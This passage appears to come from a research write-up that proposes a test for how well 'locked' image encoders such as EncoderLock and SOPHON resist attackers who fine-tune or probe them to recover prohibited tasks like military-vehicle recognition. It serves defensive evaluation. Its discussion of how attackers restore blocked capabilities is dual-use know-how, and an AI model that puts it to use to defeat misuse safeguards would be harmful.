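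The attacker may also have a better alternative than training from scratch. If another public encoder reaches 55% on military vehicles, cutting the locked encoder's accuracy from 60% to 11% lowers the attacker's best accuracy by only five points. A fuller test would include the best unlocked public encoder.

### A proposed test

The following design is a proposal based on the evidence so far, and nobody has reported running it as a whole. It starts with six domain pairs at three levels of similarity. The similarity figures are Ding and colleagues' cosines, which are only a first guide. Angles between linear heads could replace them.

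| Similarity | Same classes | Separate classes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | MNIST and SVHN (0.45) | MNIST and CIFAR-10 (0.40) |
| Middle | MNIST and USPS (0.71) | SVHN and CIFAR-100 (0.55) |
| High | USPS and Synthetic Digits (0.89) | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (0.97) |

The tester would lock every pair in both directions. If similarity makes a pair hard to lock, both directions should get harder as similarity rises. If only one does, the cause is probably something about the individual datasets. The two columns separate locks that can rely on style from those that have to block a different task.

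The prohibited tasks should also be about equally difficult before locking. The tester could use ten classes from each dataset and start with the same number of training images per class, then adjust that number for each dataset, using fewer images for easier ones, until the unlocked probes reach similar accuracies. SVHN may remain too hard for an encoder trained on MNIST, in which case the tester should report that pair separately.

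Each lock also needs a permitted domain close to the prohibited one, as video-game weapons were for the military locks. For a lock against USPS, this could be another set of plain handwritten digits. The owner shouldn't use images from the close domain to build the lock, since the aim is to measure unintended harm.

The tester needs a second dataset for the prohibited theme, collected by somebody else, because a lock may respond to the cameras, backgrounds or image compression of the dataset used to build it. Li and colleagues re-tested immunised image generators and found that they were less protected when the attacker used pictures of the same artistic style from another source. The second dataset should have matching classes, and the tester should remove any pictures that appear in both datasets.

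The tester should train each probe until its accuracy has clearly stopped rising, and try several optimisers and learning rates, because SOPHON looked much stronger after 20 training passes than after 50. Standardising the features and calculating a linear head directly would catch cases where ordinary training has failed. The tester should choose the best probe on a separate validation set and use the test set only once, because picking the highest of many test scores would exaggerate the attacker's success.

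The tester should repeat both the locking and the probing with different random seeds. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned SOPHON's model with the Adagrad optimiser for 50 passes, the average accuracy was 49.8% with a standard deviation of 32.4 points. Some runs probably recovered almost fully while others stayed near chance.

EncoderLock's results give a rough estimate of how many locks each setting needs. Its supervised lock from SVHN to MNIST-M left 32.17% in one experiment and 14.6% in another. If those two results are typical, the standard deviation is about 12 points. With five locks per setting, the average would have a standard error of about 5.6 points, and two settings would have to differ by roughly 16 points before the difference could be distinguished from noise. Five locks per setting are therefore enough to detect a failed lock but not to rank two good ones.

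Six pairs in two directions, with five locks per direction, make 60 locks. At the earlier estimate of 15 to 30 minutes per supervised lock on small images, building them would take 15 to 30 hours on one graphics processor. Extra probes and baselines would add time, but a university group should still be able to run the whole test.

### The military-vehicle case

EncoderLock's military test includes three admissible domains and repeated runs, but most of the objects in its authorised domain look nothing like a tank. A company that sells an encoder for traffic cameras or building sites would need a test whose authorised objects look more like tanks.

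The table adapts the proposed design to such a company.

| Part of the test | Possible choice | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Low similarity | Animals authorised, military vehicles prohibited | Whether the lock works in an easy case |
| Middle similarity | Cars and buses authorised | Whether it can spare ordinary vehicles |
| High similarity | Lorries, tractors, bulldozers and excavators authorised | Whether it can spare vehicles with tracks, long metal arms and heavy bodies |
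| Same classes | Trucks, aircraft and helicopters in civilian and military versions | Whether it relies on paint and markings |
| Separate classes | Civilian vehicle types against tanks, artillery and armoured carriers | Whether it blocks a different task |
| Close permitted domain | Fire engines, ambulances and agricultural machines that the owner did not use for locking | How much legitimate use the lock damages |
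| Second prohibited dataset | Photographs of the same military types from another collection | Whether the lock covers the theme or only one set of pictures |

Few owners would want to authorise military vehicles and prohibit tractors, but reversing these pairs would be worth doing once. It would show whether a weak lock comes from the similarity of the vehicles or from something specific to the military photographs.

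To use the collections by Singal and Rao and by leibnitz-lab together, a tester would have to merge individual vehicle models into types such as "tank" and "infantry fighting vehicle" before comparing accuracies. The tester would also have to search for duplicate pictures, because online collections often contain pictures copied from one another.

The prohibited tasks should include sorting vehicles into types and separating military vehicles from civilian ones. The tester should also train a head for the second task, which EncoderLock's own test left out. The high-similarity vehicles are particularly useful for this because a tank is harder to tell from an excavator than from a golf ball.

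For each task, the tester would compare the best probe on the locked encoder with a model trained from scratch on the same photographs and with a probe on an unlocked public encoder. Ding and colleagues don't report either baseline for military vehicles. With a few hundred photographs, a model trained from scratch could do badly, so even the 23.69% that the theme-only lock left might be above the threshold.
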